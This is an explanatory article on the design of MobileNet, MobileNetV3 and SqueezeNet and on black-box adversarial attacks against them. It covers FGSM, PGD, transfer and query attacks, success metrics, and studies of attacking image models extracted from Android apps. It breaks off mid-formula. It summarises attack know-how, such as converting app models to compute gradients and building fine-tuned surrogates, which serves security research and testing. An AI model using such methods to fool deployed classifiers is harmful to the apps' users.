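# MobileNet, MobileNetV3 and SqueezeNet as targets of black-box adversarial attacks

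## How the three networks are built and how black-box attacks work

MobileNet, MobileNetV3 and SqueezeNet are convolutional neural networks that sort photographs into categories, and all three are small enough to run on a phone. A group from Berkeley, Stanford and the start-up DeepScale published SqueezeNet in 2016. Google engineers published MobileNet in 2017, MobileNetV2 in 2018 and MobileNetV3 in 2019. The usual versions are trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and choose among 1,000 categories. Unless stated otherwise, ImageNet accuracy below means top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which the network's first choice is the right label.

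Like other image classifiers, these networks can fail on an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model misclassify it. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target network, and so may prepare the altered image on another network and then try it on the target. Readers need to know which design choices make these networks small to understand the experiments on whether those choices also make them easier or harder to fool this way.

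### Splitting the convolution: MobileNet

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of equally sized grids of numbers, called channels, and outputs another stack. A colour photograph enters as three channels, for red, green and blue. Deeper in the network, each channel is roughly a map of where some pattern occurs. In a standard 3×3 convolution, every output number is a weighted sum over a 3×3 window in all the input channels. A layer with 128 input channels and 128 output channels therefore needs 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights. An activation function then acts on each number separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear function between them, successive convolutions would amount to a single linear function.

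*MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) splits the standard convolution into two steps. First, a depthwise convolution slides a separate 3×3 filter over each channel, which takes 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights and doesn't mix channels. A 1×1 convolution then forms each output channel as a weighted sum of all the filtered channels at the same position, which takes another 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights. Together, the two steps are called a depthwise separable convolution and have 17,536 weights, 8.4 times fewer than the standard layer. In general, the separable version has 1/N + 1/9 times as many weights as the standard one, where N is the number of output channels, so the reduction approaches ninefold as layers get wider.

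MobileNet contains exactly this 128-to-128 layer, at a stage where the maps measure 56 by 56. A standard convolution there would need about 462 million multiply-adds (a multiplication plus an addition, the usual unit of computation), while the separable convolution needs about 55 million.

Howard and colleagues trained MobileNet with standard convolutions and with separable ones to compare their accuracy. The standard version reached 71.7% on ImageNet with 29.3 million parameters, and the separable version reached 70.6% with 4.2 million. Separable convolutions made the network about seven times smaller and lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, which largely explains why later mobile designs kept them.

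MobileNet consists of one ordinary convolution, thirteen depthwise separable pairs and a final classifying layer. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel to a standard range, and ReLU follow every convolution. The network has no shortcut connections. The 1×1 convolutions, which mix channels, account for about 95% of the multiply-adds and three quarters of the parameters, while the depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel spatially, account for 3% of the multiply-adds and 1% of the parameters.

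MobileNet has a width multiplier that reduces the number of channels in every layer by the same factor. At 0.25, the network has half a million parameters and 50.6% accuracy, so the bare name "MobileNet" in an attack paper can refer to networks whose accuracy differs by twenty points. Howard and colleagues also trained MobileNet with less regularization and milder image distortions than was customary for large networks, reasoning that small networks overfit less. A comparison of MobileNet with a large network may therefore reflect differences in training as well as design.

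### Inverted residuals, and a search program: MobileNetV2 and V3

MobileNetV3 inherits its building block from the version before it. Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *MobileNetV2*, started from the residual block, in which a shortcut adds the block's input to its output so that gradients pass more easily through a deep network. The classical residual block is wide at both ends and narrow in the middle. Theirs is the other way round, hence the name inverted residual block:

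1. A 1×1 convolution widens the input, usually to six times as many channels.
2. A 3×3 depthwise convolution filters each of the widened channels.
3. A second 1×1 convolution narrows the result again.

A shortcut connects a block's narrow input to its narrow output when the two have the same shape, so blocks that halve the resolution or change the number of channels have no shortcut.

The third step has no activation function after it, and Sandler and colleagues give a geometric reason. ReLU sets negative values to zero. In a wide layer the lost information probably survives in another channel, but in a narrow one it may be gone. They illustrate this by embedding a two-dimensional spiral at random in an n-dimensional space, applying ReLU and projecting the result back. When n is 2 or 3, distinct points of the spiral collapse into one another, while at 15 to 30 the curve comes back heavily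 bent instead. In their experiments, putting a non-linearity back into the narrow layers lowered performance by several percent. Elsewhere the network uses ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, which works better in low-precision arithmetic.

It is a surprise to work the standard example through this block. With 128 channels at each end and sixfold widening, it needs 128 × 768 + 9 × 768 + 768 × 128 = 203,520 weights, *more* than the ordinary convolution. The economy lies in keeping the ends much narrower than that. Where the maps measure 14 by 14, MobileNet carries 512 channels and spends 266,752 weights on each separable pair from 512 channels to 512. MobileNetV2 gets by at the same resolution with 64 or 96 channels, and a 64-channel block costs 52,608. (The text of the paper counts 19 such blocks, but the rows of its own table add up to 17. Ten of those have a shortcut.)

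*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), by a Google team that again included Howard and Sandler, keeps the inverted residual block and leaves most of the choice of its dimensions to a search program. The search scores each candidate network as

accuracy × (latency / target latency)^w

where latency is the time the network takes on an actual phone and w is a small negative number, so that slow candidates lose points. For the small version the team set w to −0.15, having found the older value of −0.07 unsuitable. At twice the target latency, that raises the penalty from about 5% of the score to about 10%. For the large version they skipped the new search and took over MnasNet-A1, the product of an earlier search of the same kind.

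A second program, NetAdapt, then trims the selected network layer by layer. At each step it generates variants that reduce latency by at least 1% of the starting value, trains each briefly, and keeps the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and speed. Once the network is fast enough, the team retrains it from scratch. Both programs score networks only on accuracy on clean images and speed on a phone, so MobileNetV3's level of resistance to attack is a by-product.

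MobileNetV3 also adds squeeze-and-excitation, a small subnetwork that sits after the depthwise filters in many of the blocks. It averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through two small layers to get a factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies each channel by its factor. A change in one corner of the picture can therefore strengthen or weaken a channel across the whole image. The subnetwork's inner layer is a quarter as wide as the widened block around it. Going by the paper's specification, the eight subnetworks in MobileNetV3-Large hold about 1.5 million weights, more than a quarter of the total. They help explain how MobileNetV3-Large can have more parameters than MobileNetV2 (5.4 million against 3.4 million) and still do less arithmetic (219 million multiply-adds against 300 million).

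The last novelty is the activation function. An existing function called swish, x times the sigmoid of x, gives better accuracy than ReLU, but the sigmoid is slow on a phone. *Searching for MobileNetV3* replaces it with a piecewise linear imitation:

h-swish(x) = x · ReLU6(x + 3) / 6

Hard-swish is zero for inputs below −3 and returns x unchanged above 3. Between them it follows a smooth curve that dips to −0.375 at x = −1.5, so moderately negative inputs still affect the output, as they would not under ReLU. MobileNetV3 uses hard-swish in the first layer and in the later blocks, where the maps are smaller and it adds little computation. Replacing it with ReLU throughout lowered the large version's accuracy from 75.2% to 74.5%.

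Engineers still use MobileNetV3, seven years after its release. *Hybrid Deep Learning for Traceability and Classification of Industrial Slate Tiles* (2026) uses the small version, pretrained on ImageNet, as the base of a classifier for roofing material.

### A narrow gate: SqueezeNet

In *SqueezeNet*, Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) cared more about storage than speed. They wanted to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, with a file small enough to send to a car over the air or keep in a chip's own memory. SqueezeNet takes up 4.8 megabytes, compared with 240 for AlexNet, and its accuracy is 57.5%, compared with AlexNet's 57.2%.

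SqueezeNet's building block is the Fire module. A "squeeze" layer of 1×1 filters reduces the input to a small number of channels, and an "expand" layer then applies 1×1 and 3×3 filters to those channels in parallel and stacks the outputs. In the module with 128 channels in and 128 out, the squeeze layer has 16 filters (2,048 weights) and the expand layer has 64 filters of each size (1,024 and 9,216 weights). The total is 12,288 weights, exactly a twelfth as many as in the standard convolution. The paper's table lists 12,432 because it includes 144 bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds to its outputs.

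SqueezeNet saves weights in a different place from MobileNet. The 3×3 filters in a Fire module still span every channel they receive, but they receive only sixteen. Everything the network passes on has to go through these channels, and Iandola and colleagues suspected that there were too few of them. When they widened the squeeze layers from an eighth to three quarters of the size of the expand layers, top-5 accuracy (the right label among the first five choices) rose from 80.3% to 86.0%, and the file grew to 19 megabytes. Adding shortcut connections that bypassed half of the Fire modules raised top-1 accuracy to 60.4% without making the model larger, but the standard SqueezeNet does not include them.

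The original SqueezeNet (version 1.0) has one-fiftieth of AlexNet's parameters but needs more computation. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, a catalogue of the programming library's ready-made networks, lists 0.82 billion operations per image for SqueezeNet and 0.71 billion for AlexNet. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.squeezenet* shows that SqueezeNet 1.1 cuts computation by a factor of 2.4 at the same accuracy by using 64 filters of size 3×3 in its first layer, instead of 96 of size 7×7, and shrinking its feature maps earlier. The code applies ReLU after every convolution and uses no batch normalization or shortcut connections.

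### The designs side by side

The MobileNet figures below come from the three papers that introduced those networks, and the SqueezeNet 1.1 figures come from PyTorch. The shortcut counts are based on the papers' layer tables. Any of the features in the last three columns might affect how well an attack transfers from one network to another.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Main block | Activation | Shortcuts |
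|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4.2 million | 70.6% | Depthwise separable convolution | ReLU | None |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | 72.0% | Inverted residual | ReLU6 | 10 of 17 blocks |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.5 million | 67.4% | Inverted residual, with squeeze-and-excitation in 9 of 11 blocks | ReLU in the first 3 blocks, then hard-swish | 6 of 11 blocks |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.4 million | 75.2% | Inverted residual, with squeeze-and-excitation in 8 of 15 blocks | ReLU in the first 6 blocks, then hard-swish | 10 of 15 blocks |
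| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 1.2 million | 58.2% | Fire module | ReLU | None |

Any two rows in the table differ in more than one respect. For example, MobileNetV3-Large and SqueezeNet 1.1 differ in size, block, activation, shortcuts and normalization, and they are 17 points apart in accuracy. If one of them turns out to be harder to fool, any of these differences could be the reason.

PyTorch supplies two sets of trained weights for MobileNetV3-Large, labelled V1 and V2. The labels refer to different training runs of the same network, not to the MobileNet V1 and V2 architectures. The two sets reach 74.0% and 75.3% accuracy, respectively. PyTorch's catalogue of classification models does not include the original 2017 MobileNet, so anyone who takes a "MobileNet" from it is using V2 or V3.

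### Attacks with full access: FGSM and PGD

The loss function of an image classifier, J(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes an image's pixels to raise the loss. Both can use backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network.

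The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each colour value of each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every colour value moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

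For a linear model, the best possible step ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries and uses only their signs. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) retraces Goodfellow's argument. If the model's output is a sum of its inputs weighted by w, then adding a perturbation η changes the output by w · η. When no entry of η may exceed ε in size, η = ε · sign(w) gives the largest increase, because each entry changes by the full ε in the direction that raises the output. With weights of 0.5, −2 and 0.1, the best perturbation is +ε, −ε, +ε, and the output rises by 2.6ε.

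In a linear model with three inputs, small changes to each input have a trivial combined effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for these networks, has 150,528 inputs. If the model's weights averaged 0.01 in size, changing each input by 4/255 could shift the output by nearly 24. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* hypothesises that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. In one of its tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

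The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any single colour value in an image. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software commonly rescales this to the range from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. With a budget of 8/255, a stored value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may use the full budget on every pixel. This kind of limit is called an L∞ or maximum-norm limit.

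*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger ε raises the success rate but makes the change more visible. For FGSM, the gain in success rate can be small. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites ImageNet experiments in which the error rate on FGSM images stayed between about 63% and 69% for values of ε from 2 steps to 32. This is probably because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and a large move in a straight line soon leaves that region.

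Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short strides and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The index t counts the steps, and α is the length of one step, normally well below ε. Clip moves any value more than ε from the original image back to that limit, and also keeps it between 0 and 1. With a budget of 8 levels and a step length of 2, four upward steps take the earlier stored value of 120 to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so Clip returns it to 128. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. The same loop without the random start is older and is called iterative FGSM or the basic iterative method.

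Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead.

### Attacks without access: transfer and queries

FGSM and PGD use the model's gradient, and computing it requires the weights. An attacker who has the weights has *white-box* access. An attacker with *black-box* access can at most submit images and read the model's outputs. The model under attack is called the *target*, and a black-box attacker can attack it in two ways.

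In a *transfer attack*, the attacker finds or trains a second network, the *surrogate*, whose weights they can inspect. They use PGD or a similar method to produce an adversarial example on the surrogate, then give the same image to the target without querying it first. The attack works if both networks are sensitive to the same changes. In lab experiments, the target's weights are secret only by convention, since the researcher downloads both networks from the same catalogue, computes the attack on one, and chooses not to look at the other's gradients.

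Differences in preprocessing can distort the comparison between networks. According to PyTorch, there is no standard way to preprocess an image, because resizing and rescaling depend on how each model was trained. The adversarial image has to go through the target's preprocessing, which may differ from the surrogate's, and the budget ε is comparable across networks only if the attacker applies it to the image before any preprocessing.

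A *query attack* works without a surrogate, submitting images to the target one after another and adjusting each attempt based on the earlier outputs. Some query attacks need the probabilities the target assigns, while others need only the label. Square Attack recolours randomly placed square patches of the image within the budget ε and keeps a change only if it moves the target's output closer to a misclassification. Pixle copies pixels to other places in the same image and keeps the rearrangements that lower the probability of the correct label, so it limits how many pixels change but not by how much.

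If a query attack needs thousands of attempts to fool a small network, that suggests the network itself is hard to fool, at least with that search method. A failed transfer attack is harder to interpret, because the target may be robust or may just be unlike the surrogate.

### Counting successes

*Accuracy under attack* is the share of all attacked test images that the target still labels correctly. *Relative accuracy loss* is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, divided by clean accuracy. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked images that fool the target, and it depends heavily on which images are counted. A common and sensible choice is to count only images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

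The choice of measure can decide the result. This example uses 1,000 test images and three imaginary targets, A, B and C, all attacked with the same transferred images. Before the attack, all three classify the same 500 test images correctly, and the success rate counts only those 500. We assume that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| Target | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Accuracy under attack | Relative accuracy loss | Fooled among the shared 500 | Attack success rate |
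|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750 | 450 | 45.0% | 40.0% | 125 | 25% |
| B | 680 | 425 | 42.5% | 37.5% | 110 | 22% |
| C | 580 | 406 | 40.6% | 30.0% | 140 | 28% |

The robustness ranking differs between the columns, although the networks and the attack are the same. A is the most robust and C the least when measured by accuracy under attack. The order is reversed for relative accuracy loss. B ranks first, A second and C last on attack success rate.

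A does well on the first measure largely because it started 17 points ahead of C. It does badly on the second because it lost 175 of the 250 images outside the shared set, many of which C may never have classified correctly and so could not lose. Measuring the success rate only on shared images removes that unfairness, but it also discards half of the test set, presumably the harder half. Accuracy under attack may well be what matters when choosing a network for a product, but as a test of whether a design resists transfer, it mixes robustness with accuracy on clean images.

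Some studies define success rate differently. If a study counts only the images that the target classified correctly before the attack, and the attack corrects no mistakes, then success rate equals relative accuracy loss. Some studies also drop every adversarial example that failed to fool the surrogate, which raises the success rate if the dropped images tend to fail on the target too. If a study counts every wrong answer as a success, including those the target would have given anyway, the success rate is 100% minus the accuracy under attack. The error rates of 63% to 69% for FGSM are of this last type. This definition greatly inflates success rates for small networks. At the accuracies given above, an attack that changed no pixels would succeed 41.8% of the time against SqueezeNet 1.1 and 24.8% of the time against MobileNetV3-Large.

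## Why small networks are chosen as targets

Researchers tend to attack MobileNet or SqueezeNet for one of two reasons. The first is that developers put such networks into phone apps, so an attack that fools them might do harm outside the laboratory. The second is that they are convenient to experiment on, because anyone can download trained weights, the networks run quickly, and their building blocks differ from those of ResNet and VGG, the two families of larger networks on which researchers usually compute transfer attacks.

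The deployment argument turns out to be strong for the first two versions of MobileNet, weak for SqueezeNet, and so far undocumented for MobileNetV3.

### Counting the models inside Android apps

An app that recognises objects in photographs can send each picture to a server or run a network on the phone. A network that runs on the phone is usually stored as a file in the app, so researchers can collect apps and count the files. Most counts cover only TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's format for running networks on small devices.

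Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 62,822 apps from Google Play in categories related to images. Only 101 of them contained usable TFLite models, but many of those had several, and the total came to 267. Of these, 182 were identical copies from Google Mobile Vision, a ready-made library for app developers. Huang and colleagues compared the other 85 with the trained networks on TensorFlow Hub, a public collection run by Google, and found that 43 had more than 80% of their structure in common with one of them. (The paper's introduction gives the share as 61%, but 43 out of 85 is 51%, as in its results.)

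They treat these 43 models as fine-tuned, meaning that a developer trained a public network further for a new task. Twenty-one came from MobileNet V1 or V2, nine from an object detector built on MobileNet V1, and only one from SqueezeNet.

A larger survey a year later had similar results. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) found 1,345 TFLite models in 394 of 63,112 apps, and 1,120 of the models were again unmodified parts of Google's library. Among the rest, they identified 56 fine-tuned models in 53 apps. MobileNet V1, V2 and the MobileNet-based detector accounted for 33 of these, and SqueezeNet again for one. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched 173,905 apps published in 2021 and 2022 and obtained 244 models.

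Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps and report that most were fine-tuned versions of MobileNet V1 or V2, but don't say how many. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, list 1,345 unencrypted and 21 encrypted models from 63,121 apps. *Smart App Attack*, which has the same first author, Yujin Huang, also has a total of 1,345, so the *THEMIS* collection is probably the old one with a few additions.

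| Study | Apps examined | Apps with models | Models | Descended from MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 62,822 | 101 | 267 | 30 of 43 fine-tuned models |
| Huang and Chen, 2022 | 63,112 | 394 | 1,345 | 33 of 56 fine-tuned models |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | 173,905 | 674 with TensorFlow code | 244 | – |
| Wei and colleagues, 2025 | 38,387 | 66 | 89 | "Most" |
| *THEMIS*, 2025 | 63,121 | 403 | 1,366 | – |

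In every row, fewer than 1% of the apps contain a model. *LLMAID* (2025) cites a much broader search for AI of any kind, which found it in 56,682 of 7,259,232 apps, also just under 1%. But some of the apps have very large audiences, such as Taobao, Tencent Map and the QQ browser in the 2021 collection.

MobileNetV3 doesn't appear in either breakdown by ancestor. It was fairly new when Huang and colleagues made their count, and developers may have adopted it since, but the 2025 count by Wei and colleagues also lists only V1 and V2. These counts cover Android apps, mostly TFLite files, so they provide little evidence about iPhones.

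### Why an app's model is only partly a black box

An attacker who has an app also has the file of any network inside it, while a network on a server is a true black box to outsiders. Developers can encrypt the file, but many don't. *LLMAID* cites an earlier survey of 46,753 Android apps, which found that 41% left their models unprotected. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites the same survey and reports that 66% of the protected ones could still be extracted. *THEMIS* reports a much lower rate of encryption, 21 of 1,366 models, but it counts models, most of them probably copies of Google's library, while the survey counted apps.

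An app's TFLite file contains the network's layers and weights. However, the attacker has no convenient way to compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD need, because the TFLite software only runs a network forwards, from picture to answer. Huang and Chen therefore call an app's model a *grey box*, meaning that the attacker can read its weights but can't directly apply the standard attacks.

This protection is rather fragile, since the weights determine the gradient whether or not the software computes it. Zhou and colleagues converted 226 of their 244 models, or 92.6%, to a form that can compute gradients, while existing tools had converted 16. The outputs of most converted models differed from those of the originals by less than a thousandth of the output range, and the accuracy of nine image classifiers changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. A determined attacker is therefore not limited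 to black-box attacks on most of these models.

Even without such a conversion, the public model from which an app's network was built can serve as a good surrogate. The developer of a flower-recognition app rarely has a million labelled photographs, so it is easier to take a MobileNetV2 already trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer with one that has an output for each flower, and train only that layer. All the earlier layers keep their public weights. In Huang and Chen's example, 154 of the network's 156 layers are unchanged. Developers with more data may also retrain some of the later layers.

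An attacker can download the pretrained network that an app's model was built from and compute gradients on it. If a small change to a picture disturbs the output of the shared layers, it disturbs the input to the app's new final layer in exactly the same way. But that layer is trained for a different task, so a change that makes the original network mistake one ImageNet category for another may make no difference to a network that only has to tell roses from tulips. Attacks can therefore fail even when the surrogate shares nearly all its weights with the target.

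### How well attacks on real apps have worked

Huang and colleagues attacked ten app models, all descended from MobileNet V1 or V2. For each model, they found ten suitable pictures online, altered them by running eleven attack methods on the public model it came from, and gave the altered pictures to the app's model. On average, 23% of the pictures led to a wrong answer. In a "blind" version, where they computed the attacks on a randomly chosen public network, the figure was 7%.

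The success rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the ten pictures tested per model, so each picture changes it by ten percentage points. In the blind results, all eleven methods fooled the model in an app that identifies Pokémon characters on exactly two pictures, and ten of the eleven fooled the model in an app that identifies skin cancers on exactly three. Methods as different as FGSM and random salt-and-pepper noise are unlikely to agree so closely, and a likelier explanation is that the models got those pictures wrong before anyone altered them.

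The paper's conclusion that a model is easier to attack the more it resembles its ancestor depends heavily on those two models. They had the highest similarity scores, about 97% and 98%, and the highest success rates, 45% and 57%. Across all ten models, the correlation between similarity and success was 0.93. Subtracting each model's blind rate lowers the two models' success rates to 25% and 26% and the correlation to about 0.76. An app that classifies ImageNet categories also has an adjusted success rate of 26%, with a similarity of only 48%. Resemblance to the ancestor probably helps the attacker, but less consistently than the original figures suggest.

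Huang and Chen fine-tuned the public network from which the app's model was derived, to make a surrogate closer to that model. They trained it to distinguish just two of the app's categories, including the one under attack, and computed the adversarial examples on it. To test this, they built their own stand-ins for app models and attacked 50 pictures of one category. Against a flower classifier based on MobileNetV2, examples computed on the original public network fooled the classifier on 14% of the pictures. Examples from the fine-tuned surrogate fooled it on 36%, and on 44% when the surrogate's other category was the one the classifier most often confused with the attacked category.

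The same attack succeeded less often against flower classifiers built on two larger networks, at 22% for InceptionV3 and 20% for ResNet50V2. Huang and Chen suggest that the MobileNetV2 classifier was easier to fool because it was more accurate. That is hard to establish with three networks and one kind of flower, especially since the ResNet50V2 classifier was nearly nine percentage points more accurate than the InceptionV3 one but no easier to fool. The task affected the success rate even more than the network did. When the classifiers were all built on MobileNetV2, attacks using the best surrogate succeeded on 24% of pictures of everyday objects and 78% of traffic signs.

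Attacks succeeded on 38 of the 53 apps with fine-tuned models, or 71.7%. This is a share of apps, not pictures, so it doesn't measure how often an attack on any one app would work. The 15 failures don't show that those apps were robust, since the reasons included missing lists of category names and too few pictures to train the surrogate.

In *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps*, Cao, Fan and colleagues (2021) attacked the ten apps that Huang and colleagues had studied, but without using the models' weights. They had each app's model label a collection of ordinary pictures, then trained a surrogate, a version of VGG with eleven weighted layers, to give the same labels. With a perturbation budget of 12/255, adversarial examples computed on the surrogates fooled the apps' models 66.60% of the time on average, the best-known figure in this literature. The rate for individual apps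 ranged from 34.98% to 91.10%. Blind attacks worked on only five of the ten apps.

These numbers are more trustworthy than those from the other 2021 experiment. Cao and colleagues used far more pictures, 2,657 for one app, and counted only those that the target had classified correctly before the attack. However, they didn't run a pure transfer attack, because they needed the target's outputs to train the surrogate. They also decline to generalise from ten apps to all apps.

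Cao and colleagues chose VGG after comparing 16 surrogates against an app that judges whether fruit has gone bad. The small networks, MobileNetV2, SqueezeNet, ShuffleNetV2 and GoogLeNet, were the worst surrogates, with an average success rate of 29.4%, compared with 51.4% for the four VGG networks. Huang and colleagues had traced the app's model to MobileNet, so MobileNetV2 should have done well if a similar architecture were enough to make a good surrogate, but no network in its group got above 33%. Cao and colleagues think larger networks are better at imitating the target. Of the ten models, this one also had the least in common with the public model it was derived from, so the experiment doesn't rule out that shared weights help.

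Surveys still rely on these early results. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) repeats the 66.60%, which is a proportion of pictures, and describes Huang and Chen's result, which is a proportion of apps, as a success rate above 70%. This makes the two figures look like the same kind of measurement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, reports Huang and Chen's result more plainly as "38 out of 53". It also describes attacking iPhone apps with surrogates taken from the Android versions of the same apps.

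### How small networks get onto target lists

Most papers on transfer attacks use only downloaded ImageNet networks and don't test any apps. Varying the targets is a good reason to include a small network, but it is a different reason from wanting to know whether apps are safe.

*Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) computes attacks on ResNet-50 and tests them on 14 other networks. MobileNetV2 is the only one of the 14 designed for phones. The paper's stated aim is to cover "a diverse set of architectures", and it gives no particular reason for choosing MobileNetV2.

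MobileNetV2 is no longer the most unusual target available. Wu and Luo's list contains seven convolutional networks, four vision transformers, which let every part of the image interact with every other part, and three networks built from fully connected layers. They regard transfer between convolutional networks as the easy case, because the structures are similar, and direct their new method mainly at the other two groups. By that standard, MobileNetV2 belongs with ResNet-50, although its depthwise convolutions may make it unusual among convolutional networks.

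Studies of models in apps give somewhat more specific reasons. In *THEMIS*, which concerns hidden ownership marks rather than adversarial examples, Huang, Zhang and colleagues choose MobileNetV2, InceptionV3 and EfficientNetV2 as "widely used on-device" models. Wei and colleagues study backdoors, which an attacker plants by altering the model itself. They test their method first on MobileNetV2, NASNet-Mobile, ResNet50 and VGG16, which they describe only as popular or state-of-the-art, and then on models from apps. Huang and Chen choose MobileNetV2 and two larger networks because training on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures makes these networks suitable starting points for other tasks, which is also why app developers use them.

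MobileNetV2 appears in all of these selections and in that of Cao and colleagues, who used it as a surrogate. Only Cao and colleagues used SqueezeNet, also as a surrogate, and none of the papers used MobileNetV3. None of the five papers argues that MobileNetV2's design makes it an especially informative target, but five papers are too few to establish what the whole field does.

Saving computation is a fairly weak reason to choose a small target, at least for transfer attacks. Wu and Luo attack 5,000 pictures in 50 steps each, so a single run takes 250,000 gradient computations on ResNet-50. The target then classifies each picture only once, so replacing a large target with a small one saves almost no computation. A small target does save computation in a query attack, where the target may have to classify thousands of versions of one picture, and in experiments that involve training. Cao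 and colleagues mention that training on ImageNet took over a week on a machine with eight graphics processors.

Public weights are probably a better explanation for why these networks are chosen. Researchers can download the same MobileNetV2 weights that earlier studies used and, if they also use the same preprocessing, compare a new attack's results directly with the earlier ones. Once a network has appeared in a few comparisons, it is easier to keep it than to justify leaving it out.

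### From a downloaded network to an app

Whether a transfer attack that fools a downloaded MobileNetV2 also threatens apps depends first on how much their developers have changed the network. One of the ten apps in the 2021 study, Image Checker, sorts pictures into the ordinary ImageNet categories and contains a file with the standard name of a public eight-bit MobileNet V1. Testing an attack on that public network comes close to testing it on the app. The other nine apps recognise things such as plants, actors and road conditions, so their developers had to retrain at least part of the network.

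Zhou and colleagues show how much this can matter by attacking nine classifiers, some from apps and some from TensorFlow Hub, including one for ImageNet. They limited the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values, to 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. The "full access" column below gives success rates for PGD on the converted model at the smallest limit. For the "surrogate" column, they fine-tuned a similar public network and used the largest limit.

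| Classifier | Full access, limit 0.01 | Surrogate, limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.0% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 41.4% |
| Cassava disease | 58.0% | 30.9% |
| Birds | 56.0% | 27.7% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 23.9% |
| Fruit | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Plant disease | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 12.4% |

With full access, the ImageNet classifier was the easiest to fool, by a wide margin over the models for fruit, skin cancer, plant disease and sign language. This is probably in part because ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them similar, so a tiny change to an image is often enough to change the answer. A model with a few clearly different categories can tolerate larger changes. In the surrogate attacks, however, the ImageNet classifier was only the sixth easiest to fool of the nine models. Testing it alone would have given badly wrong estimates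 of how vulnerable most of the others were, too high for some and too low for others.

The surrogate results are also much lower than the 66.60% of Cao and colleagues, even though the surrogates were fine-tuned from similar public networks. Smaller perturbation budgets partly explain the gap. In a 224 by 224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change with an overall size of 1.0, spread evenly, alters each value by less than 1/255, whereas Cao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 12/255.

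The abstract of Zhou and colleagues' paper compares the two columns' ImageNet figures, reporting a rise from 10.23% to 89.03% with perturbations a hundred times smaller. The contrast is even greater at equal perturbation budgets. With the limit at 1.0, attacks with full access succeeded on 96% to 100% of pictures for all nine classifiers, while attacks using surrogates never succeeded on more than 42%. A low transfer rate on a public MobileNet therefore doesn't show that an app is safe, because the app's attacker may have a much more effective method than transfer.

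All these success rates also depend on the altered picture reaching the network intact. Cao and colleagues added code to the apps that passed pictures straight to the model. An attacker who holds a printed picture in front of someone else's phone has to deal with the camera, the lighting and the app's cropping and resizing. It is also often unclear who the attacker would be. People who photograph a mole with a skin-cancer app want the right answer, and an outsider would need some way to alter the picture between the camera and the network. Apps that classify pictures uploaded by strangers are more exposed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples are not easy to use in the real world, but they point to progress, including a successful attack on a working face-recognition system.

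Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test their own models with full-access attacks. This tests a particular app's robustness better than a transfer attack on a downloaded MobileNet, because it uses the app's own weights and categories and doesn't depend on finding a good surrogate.

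## What theory says decides whether an attack transfers

Whether a perturbation computed on one network fools another depends on how sensitive the target is to small changes in the image, how much the two networks are sensitive to the same changes, and how far the target scores the correct label above the next most likely one. A short calculation connects these factors and shows why a surrogate that resembled the app's model could help attackers without guaranteeing success.

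### The first-order estimate

Write g_s for the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image, and g_t for the gradient of the target's loss. If the attacker changes the image by a small δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · g_t, the sum of each colour value's change times the target's rate for that value. FGSM on the surrogate sets δ = ε · sign(g_s), so

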